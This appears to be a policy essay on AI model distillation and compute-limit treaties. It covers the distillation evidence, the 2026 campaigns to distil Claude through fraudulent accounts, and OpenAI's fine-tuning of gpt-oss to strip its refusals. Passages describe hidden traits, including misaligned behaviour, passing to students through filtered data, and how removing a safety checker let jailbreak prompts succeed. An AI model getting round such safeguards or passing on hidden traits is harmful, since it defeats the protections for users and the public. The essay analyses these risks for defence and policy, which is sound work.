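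Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With τ = 1 the loss is 0.887. If the student matched the teacher exactly, the loss would be 0.802, the lowest possible. The difference of 0.085 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

Training on text gives the student less information than training on the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher happens to write the first token, the student's loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693, and the text does not show that the teacher preferred the second token to the third. The student can learn such preferences only from many examples. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) explains why developers still mostly use text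 to distil reasoning. Proprietary models often do not reveal their probabilities, and different model families divide text into different tokens, so the teacher's probabilities would not correspond to the student's tokens.

In a third method, on-policy distillation, the student generates its own answers. At each position in an answer, the teacher calculates the probability it would give each possible next token, and training moves the student towards those probabilities. The student therefore gets corrections for its own mistakes, many of which would never appear in the teacher's solutions.

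Developers usually train the student on the teacher's text first so that the student's own attempts are worth grading. For example, *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026) first trains a 4-billion-parameter student on 20,000 solutions written by a teacher. The student then makes four attempts at each of 50,000 further problems, and training uses the probabilities the teacher assigns to those attempts. Alibaba used the same order for its small Qwen3 models and, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), for later ones that also process images.

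Outside developers need only ordinary API access to train a student model on the teacher's text. To match the teacher's probabilities or have it grade the student's output token by token, they need either the teacher's weights or an API that reports probabilities. For grading, the API must report probabilities for text the student wrote. A consortium could therefore restrict API customers to training on text, the least informative method, by returning only text. Customers could still ask the teacher for written feedback on the student's work, but it would be much less detailed than token-by-token grading. If the consortium published the weights, it could no longer restrict developers this way.

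To measure the benefit of the grading, Alibaba took one 8-billion-parameter student that had already trained on teachers' text and trained it further in two ways, using only mathematics and programming problems.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher text only | 55.0 | 42.8 | 55.6 | 42.0 | not given |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 61.3 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
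| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 63.3 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation did better than reinforcement learning on every test with a tenth of the GPU-hours, not counting those used to train the teacher. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the efficiency to the amount of feedback. Reinforcement learning typically gives one reward for a whole attempt, which can run to thousands of tokens, while the teacher gives feedback on every token.

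Alibaba also suggests that distillation helped the student solve problems it could not solve before. When the student was given 64 tries at each problem on AIME 2024, the share it solved at least once rose from 90.0% to 93.3% after distillation but did not change after reinforcement learning. The exam has 30 questions, so the rise is one question. The result was the same on the 2025 exam, but the evidence is still thin.

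The tenfold saving happens to match the factor by which Pistillo and Villalobos proposed lowering the training-compute limit for distilled models. It is better evidence than most of theirs because both runs trained the same language model, but it covers only one late stage of training. At the H100 speed that Wani and colleagues assume, the longer run's 17,920 GPU-hours would be about 2.5×10^22 FLOP, less than 2% of the compute used to pre-train Qwen3-8B. Cutting that stage to a tenth barely changes the total, so the result does not justify dividing a limit on total training compute by ten.

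### When distillation beats ordinary training

Busbridge and colleagues, mostly at Apple, made the broadest comparison of distillation with ordinary pre-training. They trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. Their students learned by matching the teacher's probabilities from the start of pre-training, so they had no earlier training to build on. In simplified form, the law that the researchers fitted to the results is:

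L_S = L_T + g × (A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^γ

L_S and L_T are the student's and teacher's losses on ordinary text. N_S is the student's number of parameters, and D_S is the number of tokens used in distillation. A, B, α, β and γ are positive constants fitted to the experiments. The factor g is also positive and grows as the teacher improves relative to what the student could achieve alone. The teacher's size and training data affect L_S only through L_T.

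Their cost equation extends the rules of thumb used earlier for the distilled example:

total FLOP ≈ 6 N_S D_S + a × 2 N_T D_S + b × 6 N_T D_T

The first term is the student's training. The second is the compute the teacher uses to produce its probabilities, and the third is the teacher's own training, on D_T tokens. Setting a or b to 1 includes that term and setting it to 0 leaves it out. (The researchers replace the factors of 2 and 6 with a more exact count.)

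The researchers found that distillation never produced a better student than ordinary training with the same total compute when they counted the teacher's training, which they say is to be expected. A developer who wants one small model and has no teacher should therefore train the small model directly.

If the teacher already exists or will have other uses, distillation can outperform ordinary training, but only until the student's compute reaches a certain amount, which is higher for larger students. A compute limit would make it harder for outside developers to reach that amount, so it would tend to keep them in the range where a teacher helps most.

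An outside developer using a consortium's model has an advantage because the consortium has already paid to train the teacher. For that developer, b is close to 0 unless the consortium's prices recover the cost of training. Setting b to 1 instead of 0 makes the total for the distillation step in the distilled example roughly 24,000 times as large. Treaty drafters choose between these two values when they decide whether to count inherited compute.

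The law is less useful for estimating how much an outsider would gain. Busbridge and colleagues used the teacher's full probabilities, which an API may withhold, and measured how well students predicted English web text. They did not study the short training on worked solutions that DeepSeek did after pretraining. The point about existing teachers should still hold, but the crossover might be in a very different place.

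### What students fail to pick up

A better teacher can produce a worse student, a problem known as the capacity gap. In the law above, a better teacher lowers L_T but raises g, and beyond some point the rise in g has the larger effect. Busbridge and colleagues attribute this to a difference in how well the two models can learn, and a difference in size is only one cause of that.

If the gap were large and reliable, a consortium could worry less about its strongest models, since small students would learn little from them. Kajitsuka and colleagues tested how much the gap matters in practice. They first repeated earlier mathematics experiments and added a missing comparison with the student's score before distillation. In most cases, distillation had made the student worse. The students had already been trained extensively, and the researchers suspect that the new examples overwrote some of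 their abilities.

They then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which teachers were far ahead of students. With teachers of 14 and 72 billion parameters, distillation consistently helped on 11 tasks, 8 of which showed signs of a capacity gap. With two 32-billion-parameter teachers, one of which wrote much longer reasoning, it helped on 10 tasks, and only 2 showed a gap. When one teacher was much better than the other, its students usually did at least as well as the other's. A consortium therefore could not count on the capacity gap to protect a model far ahead of everyone else's.

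DeepSeek made its smaller models by ordinary fine-tuning on text, and their mathematics scores rose far too much for style to explain. This counts against another old doubt, that models trained this way copy style without ability. In 2023, developers who trained small models on ChatGPT's answers often got models that sounded like ChatGPT but were much less accurate. The main differences were probably that DeepSeek's data included full reasoning and that DeepSeek had checked the answers. Wani and colleagues repeat a version of the doubt when they write that fine-tuning adjusts style without adding knowledge. They present distillation as the alternative, but DeepSeek's distillation was itself fine-tuning.

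The students' abilities were still uneven. Alibaba's report includes tests of R1 and its 32-billion-parameter student that DeepSeek's table of students leaves out. The student was 7 points behind R1 on AIME 2024 but 20 points behind on AIME 2025, where it scored 49.6% against R1's 70.0%. On following instructions over several turns in several languages, it scored 31.3% against R1's 67.7%. DeepSeek's data consisted mostly of single exchanges, and its mathematics problems were mainly in Chinese and English, which may explain part of that gap. A regulator relying on two mathematics benchmarks would have overestimated how much of R1's ability the student had acquired.

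A student model also doesn't always need billions of tokens. In *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a base model on fewer than 920 distilled examples. The resulting model reasoned better than both the original and versions trained with reinforcement learning alone. It more often tried several approaches and monitored its own progress. At the average length of DeepSeek's samples, 920 examples would be about 5 million tokens, less than half of what the distilled example collects in a day. A cap on API use would therefore be even less likely to prevent distillation on this scale.

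### A start for reinforcement learning

Some AI developers argued in 2026 that distillation gets too much credit. They said that a teacher's text mainly gives a model enough skill to solve some problems, so that reinforcement learning has successes to build on, and that most of the later improvement comes from the model's own attempts. If they are right, losing access to a stronger teacher would inconvenience a capable developer but not stop it.

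DeepSeek's own work supports them for large models. Before R1, it trained R1-Zero from V3-Base using reinforcement learning without worked examples, and the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. V3-Base may have had indirect help, because DeepSeek found many answers by OpenAI models among the web pages in its pre-training data. Alibaba first trained its largest Qwen3 model on a small set of solutions written by an earlier Qwen model. Its AIME score then rose from 70.1% to 85.1% in 170 steps of reinforcement learning.

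DeepSeek says that when it first tried reinforcement learning on models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, their AIME scores did not improve meaningfully. It later used reinforcement learning to raise a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score to 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary tuned version. The distilled 7-billion-parameter model, built on a newer Qwen base, scored 55.5%. Access to a consortium's models would therefore matter most to developers with little compute, who are also the least likely to exceed a compute limit.

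Distillation and reinforcement learning also work well together. DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning on its distilled models, but expected that adding it would improve them substantially. Alibaba's distilled 8-billion-parameter model gained more than 12 points on AIME 2024 when reinforcement learning was added. This is another reason to test models only after such improvements, as Heim and Koessler recommend.

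### Can a student pass its teacher?

Some of the student models that Busbridge and colleagues trained predicted text better than their teachers. The fitted law cannot reproduce this, because it calculates a student's loss by adding a positive amount to the teacher's. But it fits the results to within about 1%, so those students were probably only slightly better.

The distilled Qwen3 model with 3 billion active parameters also outscored both of its teachers on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. It scored 89.5%, while the two models that Alibaba used as teachers scored 88.8% and 80.3%. On most other tests, it scored below the larger teacher. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) presents a form of on-policy distillation designed to help students outperform the model that grades them.

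If a consortium let outsiders distil only its harmless models, the distilled models' narrow wins on puzzles would be less worrying than heavy further training of those models. That training takes compute, which a treaty could limit.

### Hidden traits and safeguards

A teacher can also pass on traits that nobody can see in the training data. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025, calling it subliminal learning, and later papers have tested it. For instance, the researchers instruct a teacher to love owls and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a student on the rest. The student then names owls unusually often when asked for its favourite animal. According to *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), it also brings up owls in answers to everyday questions.

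*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reproduced the effect in models that process images and found it grew with the amount of the teacher's data. The paper notes that the effect can also carry misaligned behaviour and is particularly strong when teacher and student started as the same base model. Filtering a teacher's text for unwanted content might therefore not be enough to keep such behaviour out of the student.

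Other experiments suggest that the effect is fragile. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer in only one of four models with the standard method, and none for a more complex belief, that AI is superior to humans. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect to LoRA, a popular fine-tuning shortcut that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. The number of additional weights depends on a setting called "rank". Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. They found no transfer in Llama 3.1 under any setting they tried.

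The effect also depended on the standing instructions given to the student. An unaltered Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After fine-tuning on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, the figure rose to 50.4% when the test used the same standing instructions as the training, but only to 12.9% without those instructions. Nief and colleagues could not check their explanation on OpenAI's models, where Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

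The smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output are unlikely to pick up its traits through subliminal learning, because DeepSeek built them on other companies' base models. The risk is greater if an outside developer uses LoRA to train a consortium's released weights on text from another version of the same model.

None of this shows that students inherit R1's safeguards. DeepSeek's published safety tests compare R1 with V3 and rival companies' models, but give no results for the students. There is also reason to expect students to lose some protection, because much of R1's came from a separate system that checks conversations for risky content, and training on R1's text does not pass that system on. When testers used prompts designed to get around the model's refusals, R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time without the system and 4.3% of the time with it.

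DeepSeek trained the smaller models on worked solutions it had collected before the stage of reinforcement learning meant to make R1 less harmful, so those solutions could not reflect that stage. A consortium could train its models thoroughly to be less harmful before letting anyone use them, but an outsider who asked only about mathematics and programming would still see few refusals, and a model trained on the answers would have few to learn from.

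## The 2026 campaigns to distil Claude and other closed models

DeepSeek made its small models from a teacher model it owned. In 2026, American AI companies accused DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of distilling the American companies' models. These companies sell access on terms that restrict customers from training competing models on the answers. A consortium that sold access to outside developers would be in much the same position and would have more at stake.

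### The accusations of February 2026

On 12 February OpenAI sent a memo to the US House of Representatives' select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American companies' work, Bloomberg reported in the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI had been raising the matter privately since soon after R1 came out. In passages that Reuters quoted in The News, OpenAI said it had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees getting around its access restrictions, and knew that employees had written software to collect outputs for distillation. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

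Google, Anthropic and xAI made similar accusations, as Yusuf Mahmood told the same committee in April. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the most detailed one on 23 February in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It had counted more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, and over 150,000, less than 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

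MiniMax and Moonshot mostly wanted Claude's skill at programming and using software tools. DeepSeek collected reasoning on many kinds of task, and also had Claude grade answers against set criteria so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Grading makes a treaty harder to enforce, because a student model trained this way learns from the teacher's judgement without being trained on the teacher's text. An inspector who searched the training data for that text might find none.

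Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A consortium could expect distillers to switch as quickly each time it offered outsiders a stronger model.

### How a provider notices distillation

A single request is rarely enough to identify a distiller. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning, which any business might send. Such a prompt becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Unlike ordinary customers, who ask about whatever their work requires, distillers concentrate on what is most useful for training a model, and their requests tend to share a structure.

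Providers also look for links between accounts. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic found identical patterns of use, coordinated timing and shared payment methods. The February total averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which is unremarkable for one busy programmer, so a cap on each customer's use would have done little. To judge the volume, a provider has to work out which accounts belong together. Anthropic built automated classifiers to do this and to detect suspicious requests.

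Identifying the company behind the accounts requires further evidence. Anthropic compared internet addresses and technical records with what it knew of each company's systems. In Moonshot's case, the records matched the public profiles of senior staff. Sometimes other providers had seen the same actors. Anthropic said it had high confidence in all three attributions, but they rest on private logs that outsiders cannot check. A consortium that accused a state body of distillation would need evidence it could show to other governments.

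Each American company sees only its own traffic. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* cites an April Bloomberg report that the companies shared some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but limited how much because they were unsure what antitrust rules allowed. A consortium would have less of this trouble because, as the only supplier of frontier models, it could monitor all the traffic to them itself.

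### Washington's response

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memorandum about distillation. Newsday reported that he accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns against American models. The administration promised to share information with AI companies and help them coordinate and develop good defensive practices. It made only a weak commitment to act against those responsible, saying it would "explore a range of measures". The next day the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message.

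Congress was considering a firmer response, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to The Next Web, members introduced the bill on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it a week later. It would give the executive branch 180 days to identify the companies that had extracted capabilities from American models and the networks that supplied their accounts. Officials would publish a list of them and vote on adding each company to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. The president could freeze the property of listed companies but would not have to. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* defends this discretion, arguing that a threat is useful in bargaining only if the president can withdraw it.

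The memorandum did not visibly deter anyone. In June Anthropic wrote to lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had run a campaign of 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts from 22 April, the day before the memorandum, until 5 June. Reuters reported the same month that the Commerce Department had been about to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on the Entity List. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) recounts that the administration held off to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

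Uren, who writes a newsletter on cybersecurity policy, also doubts that enforcement would achieve much unless everyone's access were banned. Chinese students, professors and programmers already pay resellers for access to American models, often 70–90% below the official price, and some resellers sell records of their customers' conversations to AI companies. Distillation is a by-product of this market, which would exist without it. Uren thinks action against particular companies is more promising, but that the rest of the trade relationship makes this difficult.

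Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* sets out how such action might escalate. The government would first add the companies to the Entity List, then sanction the executives and resellers involved, and block the companies' assets only if the campaigns continued. The article accepts that China might retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals, against which the United States has little protection. The United States would therefore be risking serious harm to stop a practice whose benefit to China nobody has measured well.

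### Larger campaigns and tighter defences

By September the numbers were much larger. In a threat report published that month, Anthropic (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gave counts for five.

| Company | February report | September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
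| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count | |

The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February total. The periods differ too much to rank the companies from the table, and an exchange is not the same as a training example. Zhipu, for instance, used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. Still, DeepSeek's count for two weeks in July was about 80 times its entire February total.

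The seventh company, SenseTime, had bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. A developer who does this does not need an account with the provider, so checks on customers will not find it. A treaty that only banned outsiders from querying the consortium's models for training data would not cover it either. The treaty would have to regulate what developers train on, however they obtained it.

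One of the three broad ways a provider can make distillation harder is to restrict who gets access. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it now requires proof of identity when an account shows signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country. It bans accounts that fail the check.

A provider can also hide its model's reasoning, which is the most valuable part for a distiller. Anthropic now gives customers a summary of Claude's reasoning and keeps the original encrypted. It has also limited how customers can edit a conversation around that reasoning. The limits apply to new API accounts on several models and to every API account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November. Anthropic acknowledges that such edits have legitimate uses, and the limits force some honest customers to change their software.

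The third way is to alter the answers so that a student model learns less from them while customers still find them useful. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers test these defences without stating what they assume the attacker can do, and that a defence can look effective or ineffective depending on that assumption.

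On 12 October Anthropic announced that its newer methods were working. Early evidence in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) suggested that distillers were harvesting 90–99% less data, which the company attributed to its protection of Claude's reasoning. The harm to other customers seems modest. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026), the classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests, but a customer may have to pay for a legitimate request that they block. At that error rate, a million legitimate requests a day could lead to up to 1,000 refusals.

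A cut of 99% would hurt a company trying to match the frontier across the board, but it might not stop someone making a small model. Suppose it had applied to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges. About 1.5 million would have remained. At the average length of DeepSeek's training samples, that is some 8 billion tokens, twice what the distilled example needs. (The comparison is rough, because Anthropic measured data rather than exchanges, and summaries teach a student less than full reasoning does.)

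Withholding a model worked better. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it had not opened to the general public. Strong safeguards on one subject also helped. Zhipu tried to distil the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results. It then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because it judged their protection weaker. A consortium would have no frontier rival for distillers to turn to, but it might well still be selling older models.

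### The view from Beijing

The Chinese government does not regard distillation as an offence. In July, US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators in Chengdu that some of the data collection involved could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it involved theft, but made no concrete commitments. Reuters reported the meeting in November (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

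For the same article, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings, job advertisements and government documents. The official documents encourage distillation in general, as a way to make AI cheap enough for factories to use, but do not tell companies to distil American models. In the research papers, Chinese teams openly name American teacher models. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for instance, selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train a 72-billion-parameter Alibaba model. They also warned that relying too much on distillation would leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

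These papers show that researchers in China routinely distil American models and openly publish the work, but not that the large Chinese companies ran campaigns through fraudulent accounts. The public evidence for those campaigns still comes mainly from the American companies and the US government.

### How much distillation contributed

Anthropic wrote in February that Chinese companies' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. An American official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

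Anthropic's claim rests mainly on its traffic logs. These are good evidence that Chinese companies went to great trouble to get Claude's outputs, but much weaker evidence of how far those outputs improved the companies' models, because Anthropic cannot see the training. Anthropic adds that its own experiments found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it gives no figures in the September report. The White House has said that it holds information about the campaigns but has not published it.

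Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, responded to Anthropic's February post with a more sceptical estimate in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which would give Moonshot and MiniMax a combined 150–400 billion tokens. The Olmo 3 team had used about 20 billion for the comparable stage of fine-tuning. That is enough data to improve a model meaningfully, but Lambert did not think it was crucial. Developers have to work out how to use such data, and text from some teacher models unexpectedly makes the student model worse. Above all, the best models now need large-scale reinforcement learning. Most of the computing for it goes into generating the model's own attempts, which another model's answers cannot replace.

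Lambert judged that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next large model. That is probably right for a company as skilled at reinforcement learning as DeepSeek, but the same data could matter a great deal to someone else. By Lambert's assumption, it comes to between 1.5 and 3.75 billion tokens, not far short of the 4.3 billion that DeepSeek used to greatly improve its six small student models. The premise that DeepSeek was barely using Claude is also out of date, given the September figures. But the argument about reinforcement learning does not depend on the number of exchanges, and it fits the results for large models that DeepSeek and Alibaba published in 2025.

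Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tried to express the benefit of distillation as a saving in compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The article tentatively concludes that distillation could let a company use several times less compute, which would narrow a tenfold gap without closing it. The evidence is thin, as the article notes. DeepSeek's student models appear to save several times the pre-training compute on graduate-level science questions but hundreds of times or more on mathematics, so the estimated saving depends heavily on the test. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. The article's estimate is at least consistent with the range of 2.5 to ten times that Pistillo and Villalobos found in older studies.

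*America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), a policy memo from Fudan University in Shanghai, treats the whole campaign against distillation as politics. It argues that American companies are protecting expensive investments and that their government is using a technical dispute to restrain a competitor. Its best argument is that DeepSeek developed ways for a model to handle long texts with less computation, and nobody can copy a network's internal design from its answers. This shows that Chinese companies innovate, which few of their critics deny, but a company that innovates can also distil other companies' models.

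The memo also alleges a double standard. Stanford and Berkeley researchers trained early chatbots on text from OpenAI's models without anyone calling it theft. In March 2026 the American coding company Cursor released Composer 2, and admitted that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 only after developers noticed. The comparison with Cursor is weaker than it looks because Moonshot had published Kimi's weights for others to use. Cursor's case is more relevant to inherited compute. A Cursor employee said that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the Kimi base. That would mean Cursor added roughly three times as much compute as Moonshot had used, far more than the extra 20% in the fine-tuned example.

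Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, found that Zhipu's GLM 5.1 did better overall on ten security scenarios than Claude Opus 4.6, the model it had allegedly learned from. In each scenario, a model had to find and exploit real vulnerabilities that were not public, so Zhipu could hardly have trained for the test. Newer American models still beat GLM 5.1. Critics of Chinese distillation often claim that a student ends up worse than its teacher. Kratsios made this claim about covertly distilled models in the April memorandum, and credited them only with comparable scores on selected benchmarks.

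The result covers only ten scenarios in one field, and it is still only an allegation that GLM 5.1 learned from Opus 4.6. If the allegation is true, something besides imitation made up the difference, probably Zhipu's own reinforcement learning. If it is false, the result is not evidence about distillation, but it shows that Zhipu needed less help than its accusers suppose.

The most direct way to settle the dispute would be to train the same large model twice, with and without the American data, but nobody has published such a comparison. The next best evidence is what happens when the supply of that data shrinks. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (Reuters, in The Business Times, 26 November 2026) reported that Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November and had not done so. One unnamed source blamed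 the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation and said that new American restrictions on overseas computing could push the release into 2027.

Zhipu did release GLM-5.4 that week, built on an existing model. So the safeguards seem to have slowed the company without stopping it, which roughly fits Epoch AI's estimate. This evidence comes from one source and concerns one model, though, and computing may matter more. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing.

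### What selling access does to a compute limit

Lambert calls distillation a shortcut to more compute, and this is the main difficulty for a consortium. A customer who buys answers uses the provider's machines to do work that its own machines could not. Suppose the teacher in the distillation example, with 500 billion active parameters, had processed the 150–400 billion tokens in Lambert's estimate. It would have performed between 1.5×10^23 and 4×10^23 operations for its customers, up to two-fifths of MAGIC's limit for a whole training run. None of those operations would count against the customers under that limit. An outside developer who then trained the 8-billion-parameter student on all those tokens would use at most 2×10^22 FLOP, a fiftieth of the limit.

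By Lambert's estimate of their length, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens, and the same teacher would have used more than 10^24 FLOP on them. A consortium could easily enforce its limit on every data centre in the world while selling more compute than the limit through its own API.

The limit would still do some good. Outsiders would need their own computing for reinforcement learning, and Anthropic argues that using distilled data on a large scale also takes advanced chips. But the limit would not have the effect its proposers expected. They chose to control compute because inspectors can find chips, and Lambert points out that getting into an API that has banned you is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips.

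A consortium would also depend on governments that might not want to help. The United States had evidence it found convincing, controls on the chips that Chinese companies needed and a trade blacklist it could use, but it still put its wider relations with China first. Consortium members would often face the same choice. A treaty could at least oblige them to shut down resellers and act against distillers on their own territory. A state outside the treaty would have no such duty, and it would have a strong motive to tolerate both, since the treaty would shut its companies out of frontier AI. Some resellers work from third countries, so even a treaty that included both the United States and China would need many other signatories.

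Such a state could also answer complaints by pointing to the developer's own use of other people's work. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to a $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated books, and Chinese commentators and Elon Musk have both used the case to criticise the company. A consortium that had trained its models on the world's writing would face the same objection from states that had no share in those models. It could weaken the objection by licensing its data and giving outsiders some lawful way to learn from its models.

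Anthropic reports that a model distilled from a frontier model can help with dangerous work in biology or cybersecurity even when the collected exchanges contain little about either, because it learns general reasoning from them. If that holds up, a consortium could refuse every question about pathogens and still teach an outsider's model to reason well about them, so blocking dangerous subjects would not make every model safe to sell.

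## OpenAI's gpt-oss and what fine-tuning adds to released weights

A consortium cannot recall published weights, so it has to judge beforehand what other people could make of them. In August 2025, OpenAI tried to judge this before releasing two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model has 117 billion parameters, uses 5.1 billion of them for each token, and took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips to train. At the speed Wani and colleagues assume, that is about 3×10^24 FLOP, three times MAGIC's suggested limit.

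### OpenAI's worst-case study

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that how often an open model refuses dangerous requests is a poor guide to its risk, because anyone can retrain it. Developers of open models had mostly reported these refusal rates for the released version. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, used the company's best reinforcement learning methods to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could. They trained it to stop refusing, then trained one version for biology and another for cybersecurity. They assumed a skilled attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars who could not build such a model from scratch.

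They wanted to know whether either version would reach the level that OpenAI's policy on severe risks calls "High". In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The table compares the biology version with human experts, using OpenAI's published baselines.

| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions about biological threats | about 20% | Above the experts |
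| Unwritten laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' consensus | Between the two |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 40% on average | Above the average |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 42% for the median expert, 54% for the consensus | Below both |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below |

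OpenAI also compared the model with o3, its stronger closed model, which it had already judged to be below High. The biology version beat o3 by one point on the test of unwritten knowledge and did worse on the other tests. It generally scored higher than the other open models in the study, DeepSeek's R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, but often by a small margin. On four further tests by the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, it scored 3–5 points above R1-0528 on average. OpenAI did not fine-tune any of these models for biology, so the comparison probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead.

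Training for cybersecurity helped much less. On professional-level hacking puzzles, the resulting model scored 3 points below o3, and its gain over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. In five simulated computer networks, no model completed an attack unaided. The models failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as poor time management and clumsy use of tools.

OpenAI also tried distillation, training gpt-oss on successful solutions from an internal predecessor of o3, but the scores did not improve. DeepSeek's student models gained far more from distillation, probably because gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning and OpenAI had only a small set of puzzles to train on.

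### The decision to release

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither version reached High, and the company published the weights. It also argued that the release would add little to biological risk, because another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the tests.

A consortium could rarely use that second argument. If its monopoly worked, no outside model would match the models it trained beyond the limit, so releasing any of them would add something new. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the argument has a weakness even in an open market, because a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could reach a dangerous level.

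Three outside reviewers checked the method before the release. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made 17 of them. Its main remaining complaint was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders can see that the model fell short of experts on some tests, but not how close it came to OpenAI's thresholds.

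METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication. METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and it did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

The study also left out attackers who build on another developer's fine-tuned version of the model. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains gpt-oss for its own work and then publishes the new weights. An attacker could start from those weights without paying for the retraining. A consortium that tested only what one attacker could do with its original model would miss this risk.

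### Tests in 2026

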